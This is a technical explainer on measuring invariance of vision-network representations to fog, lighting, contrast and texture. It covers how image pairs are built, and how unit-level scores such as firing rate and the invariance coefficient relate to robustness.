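# Invariance of Internal Representations as a Measure of Robustness in Vision Models

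## What it means for a network's responses to stay unchanged

A vision network is an artificial neural network that takes an image and returns a prediction about it, such as the name of the main object or a label for every pixel. Many do well on clear daytime photographs but much worse on photographs of the same street in fog or at night. Fog, dim light, low contrast and changed surface texture are *environmental factors*, which are properties of a scene or its lighting that can change while the correct answer stays the same. A network is robust to such a factor when it keeps performing well as the factor varies. One proposed explanation is that the numbers inside a robust network hardly change when the weather or the light does. Researchers call this invariance and have devised several scores for it. The evidence that invariance accounts for robustness is mixed.

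### From image to prediction

A digital color image is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. A network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer has many units, and each unit computes one number from the outputs of earlier layers, usually by taking a weighted sum and then applying a simple nonlinear step, such as replacing negative values with zero. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's predictions for a large set of labelled images come close to the labels.

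A unit's *activation* is the number it outputs for a given image. (This differs from an "activation function", which is the nonlinear step.) Vision networks rely heavily on convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position of a grid. A layer with 16 filters on a grid of 64 by 32 positions has 64 × 32 × 16 = 32,768 activations. A layer's *representation* of an image is the vector of all its activations for that image. In this example, each image is represented by a point in a 32,768-dimensional space, where one can measure the distance between two images.

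A unit takes its input from other units, but its activation ultimately depends on the image alone. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats every activation as a function of the original image. This makes it possible to change the image and record the effect on any unit in the network.

The part of the network after the measured layer is the *readout*, which turns the representation into a prediction. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) writes this division as f(x) = f₂(f₁(x)), where x is the image, f₁ computes the representation and f₂ is the readout. In ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, f₁ can be all the convolutional blocks and f₂ the short last step that converts their output into a probability for each category. Dividing the network at an earlier layer makes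 the readout longer.

### Scoring predictions against the correct answer

The usual score for a classifier is accuracy, the share of images for which the predicted category matches the label. Segmentation networks assign a category to every pixel, and the share of correct pixels can be misleading. Suppose a car covers 100 pixels of a 10,000-pixel image. A network that missed the car entirely but labeled every other pixel correctly would still have 99 percent accuracy.

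*Intersection over union* (IoU) avoids this by dividing the area that two segmentations share by the area they cover together. Suppose the real car covers 100 pixels, and the network marks 90 pixels as car, 80 of them correctly. The shared area is 80 pixels, the combined area is 100 + 90 − 80 = 110, and the IoU is 80/110, or about 0.73. Perfect agreement gives 1, and the network that missed the car gets 0 for that category.

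*Robustness* is how well such a score holds up when an environmental factor changes. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, define it more generally using four parts: a target that should stay stable, a modifier that varies, a domain of variation and a tolerance. The target T is robust if, for every setting m of the modifier in the domain, the distance between T and its value under m is at most the tolerance α. Here the target is task performance and the modifier is the environmental factor.

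The domain and the tolerance matter as much as the other two. *Why Divisive Normalization works in image segmentation?* (Hernández-Cámara, Vila-Tomás and colleagues, 2024) reports results for a segmentation network trained only on images of clear daytime streets. Its mean IoU was 0.75 on clear test images, 0.65 on the same images with light simulated fog (visibility 600 metres) and 0.40 with dense fog (150 metres). If the tolerance is a drop of 0.15 in mean IoU, the network is robust to light fog but not to dense fog, so a claim that it is "robust to fog" needs to specify both the range of fog and the tolerance.

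Researchers use the terms "robustness" and "invariance" in different ways. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, define robustness as consistency across inputs with the same meaning, whether or not the answers are correct. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) describes robustness evaluation in terms of "invariance of predictive performance", which applies invariance to the score instead of the network's responses. Carvalho and Buhmann (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, argue that using task performance to measure robustness lacks a theoretical justification, and they propose a measure based on a theory of model validation. Performance is still the better choice for asking whether invariance explains robustness. If robustness meant stable predictions, invariance at the output would be robustness by definition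 and could not explain it.

### Invariance, exact and by degree

Let t be a change to an image, such as adding a given amount of fog. Quiroga and colleagues call a function f invariant to t if, for every image x,

f(t(x)) = f(x).

The function f can be the whole network, one layer or one unit. To be invariant to a set of changes, such as ten levels of fog, f must give the same output for all of them.

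Trained networks are rarely exactly invariant, and for some factors exact invariance would be undesirable. Fog can be so thick that two different streets produce the same grey image. A network exactly invariant to that fog would respond to each clear street as it does to the grey image, so it couldn't tell the two streets apart even in clear weather. In practice, *invariance* means the degree to which a response stays the same when an environmental factor changes. A claim about it needs to specify the factor, the range over which the factor varies and where in the network the response is measured.

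Measuring the degree of invariance also requires a common scale, which raw activations lack. In *Robustness to Transformations Across Categories*, Jang, Zaidi and colleagues (2020) point out that multiplying a unit's activation by any factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor leaves the network's performance unchanged. A drop from 0.8 to 0.7 in one unit may therefore be equivalent to a drop from 80 to 70 in another. Invariance scores differ largely in how they handle this arbitrary scaling.

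A response can stay unchanged and still be wrong, because the definition of invariance doesn't refer to a correct answer. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, studied this with vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. They drew the same data as a chart in eight styles, varying features such as the plotting library, colors and font, so the correct answer was known and identical for all eight. To illustrate the problem, they compared two hypothetical models. The first gives differing answers across the eight charts, but its most common answer is correct. The second gives the same wrong answer every time, so it looks better if the models are judged only by how consistent their answers are.

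In Khanbayov and Kurban's experiments, agreement predicted correctness better than the probabilities the model assigned to its own words on two of the three real models, and about as well on the third. Its reliability depends on how a model's errors are spread. If the wrong answers divide evenly between two alternatives, neither can take more than half of the total, so an answer with a larger share must be right. If all the errors fall on one wrong answer, even a unanimous answer can be wrong. On the questions where the models' most common answer was wrong, the errors were fairly concentrated, and Khanbayov and Kurban put the typical threshold at roughly two thirds to three quarters. They also trained a model on its own majority answers, and accuracy fell in all five runs.

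### Responses that change in a predictable way

A response can also change predictably when the image changes. A function f is *equivariant* to a change t if some fixed rule t′ describes the effect on the output: f(t(x)) = t′(f(x)) for every image x. Invariance is the special case in which t′ leaves the output unchanged.

Street-scene segmentation needs both equivariance and invariance. If the camera turns and a car shifts 50 pixels to the left, its label should shift by the same amount, but the label should stay where it is if fog comes up. The requirements are looser inside the network. Suppose doubling the brightness of an image doubles every activation in some layer. The layer is not invariant to brightness, but it has lost no information about the scene, and a readout that depends only on the ratios between activations would give the same prediction. An invariance score that compares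 the size of activations would still show a large change.

Researchers often measure invariance anyway, partly because they only have to compare two responses. To test for equivariance, they have to find the rule t′, which Quiroga and colleagues describe as difficult. Known methods assume a form for the rule and then estimate its parameters.

### Why invariance needs selectivity

A unit that outputs zero for every image satisfies f(t(x)) = f(x) for any transformation t, including fog and darkness. But it is useless, because its activation carries no information about the image. It lacks *selectivity*, the extent to which a response differs between images with different content.

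In *On Invariance and Selectivity in Representation Learning*, Anselmi, Rosasco and Poggio (2015) define a representation as invariant if two images have the same representation whenever one is a transformed version of the other. It is selective if two images have the same representation *only* when one is a transformed version of the other. A constant function, which gives every image the same representation, is invariant but not selective.

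The problem arises in real networks, and not only with dead units. A unit that responds to dog noses does not respond to a picture of an empty road, with or without fog. Jang and colleagues note that this kind of invariance does not help recognize the road, because the unit's feature is absent from the image. They count a unit's invariance only over images that activate it. Goodfellow, Le and colleagues had taken a similar precaution much earlier, in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks* (2009). Their example is a unit that keeps responding to a face as it rotates, and their score includes a check that the unit is "not simply always active".

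A network's responses can stay nearly unchanged simply because the network is insensitive to its input in general. Kvinge and colleagues rotated images in steps of 45 degrees and compared trained networks with networks whose weights were still random. The final predictions of the random networks changed less than those of the trained ones. They think this is probably because an untrained network returns much the same output for any image.

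### One unit, one layer, or the final output

The same experiment also shows that it matters where invariance is measured. The random networks were more invariant than the trained ones at the output, but less invariant in the layer before the readout.

Kvinge and colleagues prove that whenever a layer is exactly invariant, the final output is too, because the readout receives identical numbers and so returns an identical prediction. They also prove that the output can be invariant when the layer is not. Suppose a layer has two units, and the readout chooses "road" if the first activation is larger and "car" if the second is. If an image gives the activations (3, 1) and a brighter version gives (6, 2), both activations have doubled, but the prediction is "road" both times.

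Near a boundary between categories, a small change in activations can change the prediction. If the activations go from (2.00, 1.95) to (1.95, 2.00), each changes by less than 3 percent, but the prediction changes from "road" to "car". Invariance in a layer therefore guarantees an unchanged output only if the invariance is exact. The network can still fail when a layer scores 97 percent on a reasonable measure of invariance.

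Measuring single units could reveal differences that an average over the whole layer would hide. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that separate groups of units in one network may be invariant to different transformations. The final output is the easiest place to measure, but it gives the least information about what happens inside the network. Most of the work before 2023 measured there, according to Quiroga and colleagues.

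### The claim that invariance explains robustness

Hernández-Cámara and colleagues compared a standard segmentation network with a version that contained four layers of divisive normalization, an operation that divides each response by a constant plus a weighted sum of the activity around it.

1. The modified network is more robust. In dense fog its mean IoU was 0.48, against 0.40 for the standard network. On clear images the two were close, at 0.77 and 0.75, so fog cost the modified network 0.29 and the standard one 0.35.
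2. The modified network's responses change less. The IoU between its prediction for a clear image and its prediction for the same image in dense fog was 0.61, against 0.48 for the standard network.
3. Therefore the smaller change is why the modified network is more robust.

The numbers support the comparisons of performance and of responses. But to conclude that divisive normalization improves robustness by reducing the change in responses, we would also need to know that it doesn't improve robustness in another way and reduce the change only as a side effect. Jang and colleagues describe one such alternative for networks whose training includes altered images. Some parts of the network may specialize in altered images and others in normal ones, so that performance holds up even though the representation changes a great deal. They add that a high but imperfect degree of invariance may have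 nothing to do with robustness.

Another limitation is that Hernández-Cámara and colleagues make a claim about the network's inner representation, while their overlap of 0.61 compares final predictions. Two nearly correct predictions must resemble each other, whatever happened in the earlier layers, so greater robustness can by itself raise the invariance measured at the output.

Researchers want an explanation of this kind because performance scores alone don't provide one. A fall in IoU shows that a network fails in fog, but not which layer is responsible or what to change. Goodfellow and colleagues made this complaint in 2009, and added that task performance cannot identify which invariances a feature has. For self-driving cars, where a missed pedestrian can be fatal, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues stress the need to predict where a system will fail.

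Invariance could also reduce the amount of training data needed. Anselmi and colleagues consider an object that fills a window of k by k pixels somewhere in an image of p by p pixels. If the representation is already invariant to position, a linear learning method needs (p/k)² times fewer examples, or 25 times fewer for a 20-pixel object in a 100-pixel image. The same reasoning suggests a way to test whether invariance explains robustness, which Jang and colleagues used in their experiments. Suppose a network is trained on cars in clear and foggy weather, but on buses only in clear weather. If invariance to fog makes the network robust, it should recognize buses in fog too. If the robustness comes from parts of the network that specialize in foggy cars, there is no reason to expect it to extend to buses.

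## Making image pairs that differ in one environmental factor

To measure invariance to an environmental factor, researchers need pairs of images that show the same scene and differ only in that factor. They can make such pairs by starting from one scene and changing a single property of it. Sorting existing photographs into dark and bright ones doesn't produce such pairs. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues found that street photographs taken at night are darker than daytime ones but also have much higher contrast, because of streetlights and neon signs. The streets and cars differ too, so if a network responds differently to the two groups, any of these differences could be the reason.

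### Formulas for luminance and contrast

Hernández-Cámara and colleagues first convert each image from red, green and blue to a color space called ATD. It has one channel for light against dark (A), one for red against green (T) and one for yellow against blue (D). The mean luminance of an image, μ_A, is the average of channel A over all pixels. The achromatic contrast is

C = √2 · σ_A / μ_A,

where σ_A is the standard deviation of channel A over the image. Because of the division by the mean, a difference of 20 units counts for more in a dim scene than in a bright one. The √2 makes C agree with the usual definition of contrast for stripes that vary as a sine wave. Stripes with mean μ and amplitude a have a standard deviation of a/√2, so C is simply a/μ.

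Chromatic contrast combines the variation in the two color channels, again relative to the mean luminance:

C_chro = √2 · √(σ_T² + σ_D²) / μ_A.

An example with four pixels shows how different edits affect luminance and achromatic contrast.

| Edit | Luminance of the four pixels | Mean | Standard deviation | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40, 60, 40, 60 | 50 | 10 | 0.28 |
| Multiply everything by 0.6 | 24, 36, 24, 36 | 30 | 6 | 0.28 |
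| Multiply only the deviations from the mean by 0.6 | 44, 56, 44, 56 | 50 | 6 | 0.17 |
| Add 50 to everything | 90, 110, 90, 110 | 100 | 10 | 0.14 |

Multiplying every pixel by a constant changes an image's luminance but not its contrast. Shrinking the pixels' deviations from their mean changes only the contrast. Adding a constant, as haze does when it scatters light toward the camera, changes both.

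μ_A also appears in the formula for chromatic contrast, so darkening only channel A to 0.6 of its original values raises chromatic contrast by a factor of 1/0.6, or 67 percent, although the color channels haven't changed. Changing luminance alone requires multiplying all three channels by the same factor.

### Modified versions of 100 street scenes

Hernández-Cámara and colleagues applied such edits to 100 images from Cityscapes, a collection of daytime street photographs from German cities with a category label for every pixel. They multiplied the mean luminance, achromatic contrast and chromatic contrast by ten evenly spaced factors from 0.5 to 1.4, then converted the images back to RGB. The edits don't move any objects, so the original labels still apply.

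They describe the result as a three-dimensional grid, with one axis for each property and 100 images at every point. With ten values per property, a full grid would have 1,000 versions of each image, or 100,000 images in all, but their summary of the data lists 3,300. The page for the released data, *IPL-CityscapesLuminanceContrasts-dataset*, gives a range of 0.5 to 1.5, which is eleven values in steps of 0.1. Changing the three properties one at a time, with eleven values each, would give 3,300 images. Anyone reusing the set would need to check which combinations it contains.

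Changing the color of the light is harder, because a photograph doesn't record how a surface would look under another lamp. A surface's color depends on how much light it reflects at each wavelength, and a camera reduces this whole spectrum to three numbers. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues therefore estimated the missing spectra:

1. They assumed a white light with equal energy at all wavelengths.
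2. For each pixel they looked through a database of measured surface reflectances for the one that would come closest to the pixel's color under this light.
3. They replaced the white light with colored ones, using 20 hues at six levels of saturation, and computed the new color of every pixel.

This gives 120 versions of each image and 12,000 in total, which *IPL-CityscapesIlluminants-dataset* makes available.

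The method treats the scene as a flat mosaic of matte patches, so it leaves out light reflected between objects, such as the reddish light a red car throws onto the road beside it. The estimated reflectances also aren't unique. Two surfaces can match under white light but look different under orange light, and the original three numbers aren't enough to tell which surface was in the scene. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues call these "gross approximations" and accept them because the images look reasonable. They also note that the most saturated lights produce images that would hardly occur in real life.

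### Simulated fog

Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, added fog to Cityscapes photographs with a standard optical model of daytime fog. Fog weakens the light that travels from a surface to the camera, and it scatters daylight into the camera as well. For each pixel,

I = R · t + L · (1 − t), where t = exp(−β · ℓ).

Here R is the pixel's value in clear weather, L is the value of the scattered daylight and ℓ is the distance to the surface in metres. The transmission t is the share of the surface's light that reaches the camera, and β sets the density of the fog. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which t drops to 0.05. That distance is 2.996/β.

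Sakaridis and colleagues made five densities. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues used three of them, with β at 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 and visibility of about 600, 300 and 150 metres. (They print the two higher coefficients as 0.1 and 0.2. These must be misprints, since they would mean visibility of 30 and 15 metres.)

Suppose the four pixels from the earlier example belong to a wall 50 metres away, the fog is the densest of the three and L is 200. Then t is exp(−1), or 0.37, and the luminances 40 and 60 become about 141 and 148. The mean rises from 50 to 145 and C drops from 0.28 to 0.04. Chromatic contrast drops too, because the scattered light is nearly white. The effect also depends on distance (t is 0.82 at 10 metres), so no single adjustment of luminance and contrast over the whole image can reproduce fog.

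The distance ℓ is the least reliable input. Cityscapes provides only estimates of it, computed from the differences between the left and right images of a stereo camera, and these estimates have large holes and errors. Sakaridis and colleagues divided each image into about 2,000 regions and fitted a plane to the distances in each reliable region. They then gave each unreliable region the plane of a nearby region with a similar color. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) avoids the problem by adding fog to computer-generated streets, where every distance is known. Judged by eye, its images look far more realistic than the older ones, which show artifacts.

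Sunlight is another problem, because the sharp shadows and high contrast of a sunny street remain after the fog is added. Sakaridis and colleagues found that such images do not resemble real fog very well. They kept only scenes with an overcast sky and a correct estimate of L, which left 550 of 3,475. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues tested on foggy versions of 500 scenes, which probably include many sunny ones.

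Some evidence suggests that the simulation captures part of what makes real fog difficult. Sakaridis and colleagues took a network trained on clear scenes and trained it further on 498 of their selected foggy images. Its mean IoU on 101 photographs of real fog rose from 0.349 to 0.378. Training on fog simulated with a cruder method of filling holes in the distance map raised it only to 0.362.

### Two meanings of "texture"

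Hernández-Cámara and colleagues use "texture" for the energy of local variation in light and color, which they measure as contrast. Most other work on vision networks uses the word for a surface pattern, such as brick or fur, as opposed to the shape of an object. The two can change independently. Shrinking the deviations in (40, 60, 40, 60) makes the stripes fainter but leaves their pattern unchanged, while rearranging the pixels as (40, 40, 60, 60) gives a different pattern with exactly the same mean and contrast. C is also a rough measure of local variation because it covers the whole image, so a bright sky over a dark road can give a high value with no fine pattern anywhere.

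Interest in surface pattern goes back largely to Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, which keeps the layout of one image and imposes the surface appearance of another, to make a picture of a cat with elephant skin. ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64 percent. They concluded from many such images that networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, recognize textures more than shapes. The same network learned to rely on shape when they trained it on stylized images.

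Later work has weakened that conclusion, mostly by questioning how the images were made. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that the transferred "texture" also carries color and pieces of outline, and covers the background as well as the object. They instead removed one kind of information at a time. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80 percent of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away fine surface detail, but only 28 percent when they cut the image into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which breaks up local shape. The comparison isn't quite even, because by their own measures the filter leaves about half of the texture, while the shuffling leaves less than a fifth of the shape.

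The usual "shape bias" score also has problems. It is the share of shape choices among all the times a network chooses either the shape or the texture category. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that a network with 8 percent accuracy on shape and 2 percent on texture gets the same score as one with 80 and 20 percent. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that masking the background texture raises the score even though the network is unchanged.

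Kim and colleagues also asked 88 people to name the shapes and textures. In the standard set, agreement was 0.29 for textures and 0.73 for shapes, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They built a new set using stricter definitions, in which texture is a pattern that repeats in patches of different sizes and shape is geometric structure that does not repeat. Agreement on the new set was higher, at 0.80 for textures and 0.98 for shapes.

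The question is still open. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) again finds that standard networks mainly follow texture, but it tests them on images with conflicting shape and texture, a method that Burgert and Kim criticize. It also includes images stylized at three strengths, so surface texture can be varied by degree, much like fog. However, style transfer can also change colors, contrast and parts of the outline, which makes these images less suitable for measuring invariance.

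### Editing, filming and rendering

Besides editing photographs, researchers can take pairs from video or build a 3D scene and render it twice.

| Method | Control | Realism | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a photograph | Precise for luminance and contrast; fog and colored light require estimates of distance or reflectance | Real scenes, simplified physics | Low, and existing labels carry over |
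| Natural video | Limited to changes that occur while filming | High | Filming, but no need to program the change |
| Re-rendering a 3D scene | Precise for anything in the scene file | Depends on the models and the renderer | Requires detailed 3D models and computing time |

Goodfellow and colleagues used video because some changes, such as an object turning in depth, are hard to program. They filmed at 60 frames per second and compared image patches up to five frames apart. For sideways motion, the invariance scores were close to those from artificial striped patterns. The match was weaker for rotation, and they mention that turning the camera by hand added other small movements. Video works less well for fog and daylight, because they barely change in five frames, or a twelfth of a second, while images taken an hour apart also differ in where the cars are.

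A 3D scene makes it possible to change only the light and keep every object in place. In *MAPS*, Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,618 detailed 3D models of objects from 560 categories. Their program renders each model and lets a user set nine properties independently: the hue and saturation of the background, four properties of the camera position, and the direction (two angles) and power of the light. Surface texture isn't one of the nine, but it is one of the properties varied in *PUG* (2023), a set of images made with a video-game engine.

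Robotics researchers use the same approach. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) edits the scene definition file to vary the light's color and direction, the strength of highlights, and whether there are shadows. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025) replaces the floor and wall materials without changing the geometry, which alters surface pattern more cleanly than style transfer does. In *The Right Future for Action*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) re-rendered the same moment of a robot task with different lighting or a different table surface to see how much the network's internal state changed.

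Rendered scenes can differ from photographs in unintended ways. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues compared street photographs with images from a driving simulator and a video game, and found different distributions of luminance and contrast in each. Even an unmodified rendering may therefore be unusual input for a network, and the network's invariance on rendered images may not carry over to real streets.

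The most realistic pairs come from changing a real scene and photographing it again. *RoboSnap* (2026) did this for a robot's workspace by switching off the room light or covering the table with a tablecloth, one change at a time. This is much harder outdoors. *Dataset for HDR4CV* has photographs of only four scenes, each under four kinds of lighting. *A Dataset of Multi-Illumination Images in the Wild* describes such collections as "notoriously hard to capture".

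### How image pairs go wrong

Image files usually store values from 0 to 255. If an edit multiplies pixels of 200 and 240 by 1.4, the results are 280 and 336, and the file stores both as 255. This clipping erases the difference between the two pixels. It can be detected by counting the pixels at 0 and 255 before and after the edit, or by recomputing the mean and contrast from the saved image, since clipping makes them differ from the intended values.

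One can avoid clipping by blending the image toward a medium grey, as Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner (2019), in *Manifestation of Image Contrast in Deep Networks*, did. On a scale from 0 to 1, their formula for a contrast level of c percent is

I_c = (c/100) · I + (1 − c/100)/2.

The result always stays between 0 and 1, but the mean moves toward 0.5. For example, a dark image with pixels of 0.16 and 0.24 has a mean of 0.20 and a C of 0.28. At a level of 60 percent, the mean rises to 0.32 and C falls to 0.11 instead of the expected 0.17. The contrast test is therefore also partly a test of luminance.

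Detecting factors that change together requires measuring the properties that should have stayed the same. Burgert and colleagues did this on 800 images for several filters meant to remove texture and keep shape. They scored texture by local variation and fine detail, and shape by how well edges survived, with the original image scoring 1 on both. A bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but spares strong edges, left 0.52 of the texture and 0.80 of the shape. A simple box blur left 0.19 of the texture but only 0.36 of the shape, so a change in a network's response to that blur could come from the loss of either. Fog necessarily changes several properties together. Pairs with and without fog can still support a claim about fog, but attributing the effect to lower contrast also requires pairs that differ only in contrast.

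A change can also remove information that the task requires. In the densest of the three fogs, only 5 percent of the light from a surface 150 metres away reaches the camera. A difference of 20 brightness levels shrinks to one, and rounding can erase the remaining difference. Once that happens, no network can label the surface from its own pixels, so a changed response is not a defect.

If one network's performance drops to chance, that suggests but doesn't prove that the change to the images removed the information needed for the task. When Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner reduced contrast to 1 percent, all thirteen standard networks they tested fell to chance. They then trained five of these networks further on images of varied contrast. At 1 percent contrast, the five reached about 70 percent of their normal accuracy on average, so the information was still in the images.

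Human performance is a useful second check, but not a conclusive one. In *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025), 19 people classified images distorted at five intensities, and the best networks matched or beat the best participants. For rendered objects, Galella and colleagues searched for settings at which a standard network recognizes each object. They found such settings for all 2,618 objects, although five long or thin ones, such as a bullet train, needed a closer camera.

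Finally, the network may have seen the change during training. If it learned from foggy images, for example, its responses to fog can be stable for that reason, and we learn little from the test about how it would handle an unfamiliar factor. One sign of this is a score that hardly changes as the environmental change gets stronger. When Hernández-Cámara and colleagues included fog in the training images, the standard network's mean IoU was 0.78 in clear weather and 0.77 in dense fog. The training images may not need to include the exact density tested, since Sakaridis and colleagues found that networks trained on a given fog also did well in lighter fog and got worse only in denser fog.

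It is hard to find an environmental factor that a network trained on images from the web hasn't already seen. Li and colleagues searched a web collection of 400 million images and easily found noise, blur and weather effects like those in ImageNet-C, a standard robustness test. They then invented six distortions that almost never occur online, such as rebuilding a photograph from tiles of other pictures. These are new to the network, but they aren't environmental factors. To test whether a design feature makes a network invariant to fog, it is simpler to control the training images, as Hernández-Cámara and colleagues did when they trained networks only on images of clear daytime streets.

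## Scoring single units

Given a set of image pairs, one can record a unit's activation on each original image and on its changed version. Suppose a unit's activations are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 on three street photographs, and half those values on dimmed copies.

| Image | Original | Dimmed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Judging how invariant this unit is requires comparing the drop in its activation with some reference. Goodfellow and colleagues check whether the activation stays above a threshold. Jang and colleagues compare the drop with the size of the activations, and Quiroga and colleagues compare it with how much the unit's activation varies from image to image. These scores measure different things, so the same unit can be invariant by one score and not by another.

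### Firing rate

Goodfellow and colleagues treat a unit as a detector that fires when its activation exceeds a threshold t. Let f(x) be 1 if the unit fires on image x and 0 if it doesn't. The *global firing rate* G is the average of f over randomly drawn images. The *local firing rate* L is the share of changed images on which the unit still fires, starting from the images that activate it most:

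L = (1/|Z|) Σ_{z∈Z} (1/|T(z)|) Σ_{x∈T(z)} f(x).

Z is a set of images that activate the unit almost as strongly as possible, and T(z) is the set of changed versions of z. The score is S = L/G.

Dividing by G prevents a unit from scoring well through useless invariance. A unit that fires on every image has L = 1 and G = 1, so it scores 1, the same as a unit that fires at random. Goodfellow and colleagues choose t separately for each unit so that G is 0.01, which makes 100 the highest possible score. For units that repeat one value so often that no threshold gives exactly 1 percent, they accept a higher rate. If a unit can have negative activations, a low value may indicate its feature, so they flip the sign when that gives a better score.

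A network's score is the average of S over only the top-scoring share p of the units in its deepest layer, so that units that encode properties such as an object's position don't lower it. Quiroga and colleagues object that there is no rule for choosing p. The original experiments used 100 percent in one case and 20 percent in another.

The threshold is the weak point. In the example, it would have to come from a much larger set of images, since three are too few to define a rate of 1 percent. Suppose images 1 and 2 are among those that activate the unit most strongly, and T(z) contains both the original and the dimmed copy.

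| Threshold t | Activations that count as firing | L | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8, 0.4, 0.6, 0.3 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.35 | 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.75 | 75 |
| 0.50 | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.5 | 50 |

The unit's responses are the same in every row, so whether it appears perfectly invariant depends only on the threshold. With t at 0.5, a drop from 0.8 to 0.51 doesn't lower the score, but a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a failure to fire. The score also ignores image 3 because it uses only the images that activate the unit most strongly.

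The 2009 results are now mainly of historical interest because the types of network they concern have largely gone out of use. Goodfellow and colleagues began with autoencoders, in which each layer learns to reproduce its own input. They trained 378 single-layer versions on small patches of outdoor photographs, varying the sparsity (how rarely units are active) and the weight decay (a penalty on large weights). A network with neither constraint scored 25.88, and the best network scored 32.41. At a global rate of 1 percent, these scores mean the units kept firing on about 26 and 32 percent of the changed patches. Stacking up to three layers produced a small but statistically significant increase in invariance, though tuning sparsity and weight decay produced a larger one. The deeper networks lost a little invariance to sideways motion but gained a larger amount of invariance to rotation.

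Depth made a bigger difference in a convolutional deep belief network, which builds in some tolerance to movement by pooling the responses of neighboring units. The score rose from 68.7 in the first layer to 95.3 in the second for shifted stripes, and from 10.7 to 19.3 for videos of objects rotating in 3D. These scores aren't comparable with the autoencoders' because the units respond to patches of different sizes. Goodfellow and colleagues mention that videos could also test the effect of illumination, but they didn't test it.

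At least two later papers use the score, though Quiroga and colleagues knew of only one. *Locally Scale-Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) applies it to images scaled by factors from 0.3 to 1.2, again averaging over the top 20 percent of units. *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units* (2016) applies it to networks trained on ImageNet and on CIFAR, a collection of small color photographs. The scores in the 2016 paper also generally rose with depth, but not steadily. In one ImageNet network they peaked at the first, fourth and seventh convolutional layers.

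### Invariance coefficient

Jang and colleagues measure how much the strength of a response changes. They first divide each unit's activation by its largest value over all the original and changed images, which removes the arbitrary scale. For an image x and its changed version Tx, they then compute

h(x) = 1 − |f(Tx) − f(x)| / (f(Tx) + f(x)),

where f is now the normalized activation. The result is 1 if the activation stays the same and 0 if it drops to zero or rises from zero. If the weaker of the two activations is a fraction r of the stronger, the formula simplifies to 2r/(1 + r). In the example r is 0.5 for every image, so h is 0.67 each time. A drop of 10 percent would give 0.95, and a drop of 90 percent would give 0.18.

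The *invariance coefficient* of a unit is the average of h over the images that activate it. An image counts if the normalized activation exceeds a threshold τ for the original, the changed version or both. This guard excludes images for which the unit is inactive for both versions. Image 3 of the example has a normalized activation of 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, which is just enough to count at either threshold Jang and colleagues use. The unit's coefficient is 0.67 with or without this image.

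A high τ makes it more certain that the unit's feature is present, but it may exclude weaker activity that the network relies on. Jang and colleagues settled this by ablation, which means forcing chosen units to output zero and measuring how much accuracy the network loses:

1. They tried values of τ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. For each value they set all the inactive units to zero, image by image.
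2. They kept the highest τ for which this cost only about 1 percent of accuracy.
3. As a check, they silenced the active units instead. If those units do nearly all the work, accuracy should fall to chance.

This gave a τ of 0.1 for an AlexNet trained on faces and 0.05 for a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. At these thresholds, 10 to 20 percent of the units were active on a given image, and each unit was active on 1 to 20 percent of the images. Silencing the active units left accuracy very low but above chance, so the inactive units carry a little redundant information.

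Jang and colleagues used the same method to test the rule that counts a unit as firing on only 1 percent of images. They varied that share from 0.5 to 40 percent and silenced either the firing or the non-firing units. Even at 20 percent, the units that the rule treated as inactive contributed a good deal to accuracy. They therefore call the 1 percent rule incomplete, because it finds images on which a unit is certainly active but misses many others on which the unit helps the network recognize the object.

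One weakness of the coefficient is that its threshold excludes silent units but not units that are always on. A unit that outputs 1 for every image exceeds any τ below 1 and gets a perfect coefficient of 1. Such units can't have been common in these networks, since most units were active on a fifth of the images or fewer, but new networks are worth checking for them.

If a unit's activations on the original and changed images were independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, h would average 2 − 2 ln 2, or about 0.61. A coefficient of 0.67 would therefore be only slightly above chance. The formula also requires non-negative activations. For example, activations of 0.5 and −0.3 would give 1 − 0.8/0.2, or −3.

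h uses an absolute value, so it doesn't show whether the response grew or shrank. Jang and colleagues also compute a signed version, (f(Tx) − f(x)) / (f(Tx) + f(x)), which is −0.33 for the example unit. This version can reveal units that specialize in changed or original images, because a unit that responds only to changed images gets 1 and one that responds only to originals gets −1.

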